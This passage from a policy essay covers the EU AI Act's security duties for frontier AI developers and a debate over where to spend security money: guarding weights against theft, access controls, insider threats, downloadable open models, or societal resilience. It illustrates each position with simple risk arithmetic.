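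There is still one good reason to aim above SL3. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* predicts that AI models will make poorly resourced attackers steadily more dangerous, which would narrow SL3's safety margin against criminals.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act turns part of this into law. It applies to developers anywhere that offer their models in the EU. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the buildings and machines that hold it. Developers that publish the weights of such a model must still assess and reduce its systemic risks.

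The Act does not specify what "adequate" means. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, whereas its Code of Practice sets out extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks. The code is voluntary, but a developer that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's AI code of practice must state which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include insiders and outside non-state attackers. The code also calls for encryption, strict limits on access, checks on staff, and a record of every place the weights are stored. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. No leading Chinese developer of open models was on the first list of signatories, but the EU AI Act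 still applies to any that offer their models in Europe.

The code exempts developers from its security chapter for any model weaker than one that anybody can download, because a thief would gain nothing by stealing the weaker model. This directs security effort to the newest models, where it reduces the most risk.

The law is weaker on deployed systems. The Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as safety systems in critical infrastructure, require protection against tampering and poisoned data, which would help prevent subversion. Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers have delayed those rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. They also doubt that regulators have the technical staff to enforce the Act for agents. Without enforcement, the companies that most need to improve may change little.

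According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York require leading AI developers to publish a safety framework, but US federal law has no equivalent requirement.

### The dispute over priorities

People who disagree about where to spend additional security money often agree on how non-state actors could get dangerous AI, but differ on one of the numbers in the risk model.

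Those who would protect weights first think that the harm from a theft is much larger than 10. A thief can publish the file, and then every other attacker has it. If each theft led to 100 harmful downloads, the yearly risk from theft would be:

2 attempts × 2% × 100 = 4.0

That is twice the risk from hijacking, and halving the chance of theft would reduce the risk by 2.0. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to prioritize protecting the most advanced weights. The case for protecting weights is very strong when a model has an ability that open models will not have for years. It is weaker for hacking, where a published copy would be ahead of open models for only a few months.

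The case for controlling access first is that unauthorised use is attempted more often than theft and is more likely to succeed. Outsiders and contractors have already used a restricted model without permission, while nobody is publicly known to have stolen a finished leading model. Access controls are also cheap and quick to install. A company has its priorities wrong if it spends its first million on an isolated data centre while 50,000 vendor workers can use its models without filters. But access controls do nothing about a stolen copy, so putting them first is not a reason to neglect defences against theft.

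Others would start with insiders, because an employee can turn an almost hopeless theft into an easy one. Suppose one of the two thieves in the model is an insider with a 20 percent chance of success:

1 attempt × 20% × 10 = 2.0

That one person adds as much risk as all 20 hijackers. The nuclear record supports the argument, and so does Anthropic's decision to exclude its most privileged staff from the threats it promised to stop. But there is no known case of an AI company employee giving a dangerous model to a violent group. Strict vetting also casts suspicion on many innocent people, so the sensible first step is to limit what any one person can do. Such limits work against both dishonest employees and outsiders who have taken over an honest employee's account.

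A fourth group thinks these views leave out the largest source of risk, which is capable models that anyone can download. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, complains that Anthropic keeps Mythos 5 for invited partners while models it considers equally capable, such as GLM-5.3, "roam free". The comparison is overstated, because GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5. Still, the underlying point holds, because once a dangerous ability is free to download, securing the closed models protects only whatever lead they still have.

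For hacking, that argument is already largely correct, but it is largely too late to act on it because nobody can recall GLM-5.3. For biological weapons, acting on it could still make a great difference, and filtering the training data would affect most users little, since few need to know how a pathogen could become a weapon. Agreement among the leading open developers on that subject would probably reduce more risk than any further measure at a closed company. But it would be hard to reach, because some of them are in China and some in the United States, and each would have to trust the others to keep to it.

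Finally, some money could go to hospitals, software maintainers and public health agencies instead of AI companies. This spending on resilience lowers the harm from an attack however the attacker got the AI. If it reduced every harm in the model by 10 percent, total harm would fall by 0.24 in a world without dangerous open models, about as much as from halving the success rate of theft. With 100 harmful downloads, total harm would fall by 10.2, far more than from any defence at a closed company.

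Some of these measures already exist. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a known pathogen, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite this screening as a model for AI safeguards. Faster software updates protect a hospital from criminals whether they stole, rented or downloaded their AI model. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study also ranked incident response plans third for cost-effectiveness, information sharing sixth and government background checks tenth.

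Resilience is difficult because no single organization is responsible for it. An AI company can require two-person approval by next month, but it cannot make thousands of hospitals install their updates. Spending on resilience also has to start well before the danger arrives, when it is hardest to justify. Spending on guarding weights and spending on resilience make each other more useful, because a few months' delay in the spread of a dangerous model helps more if somebody uses those months to prepare.
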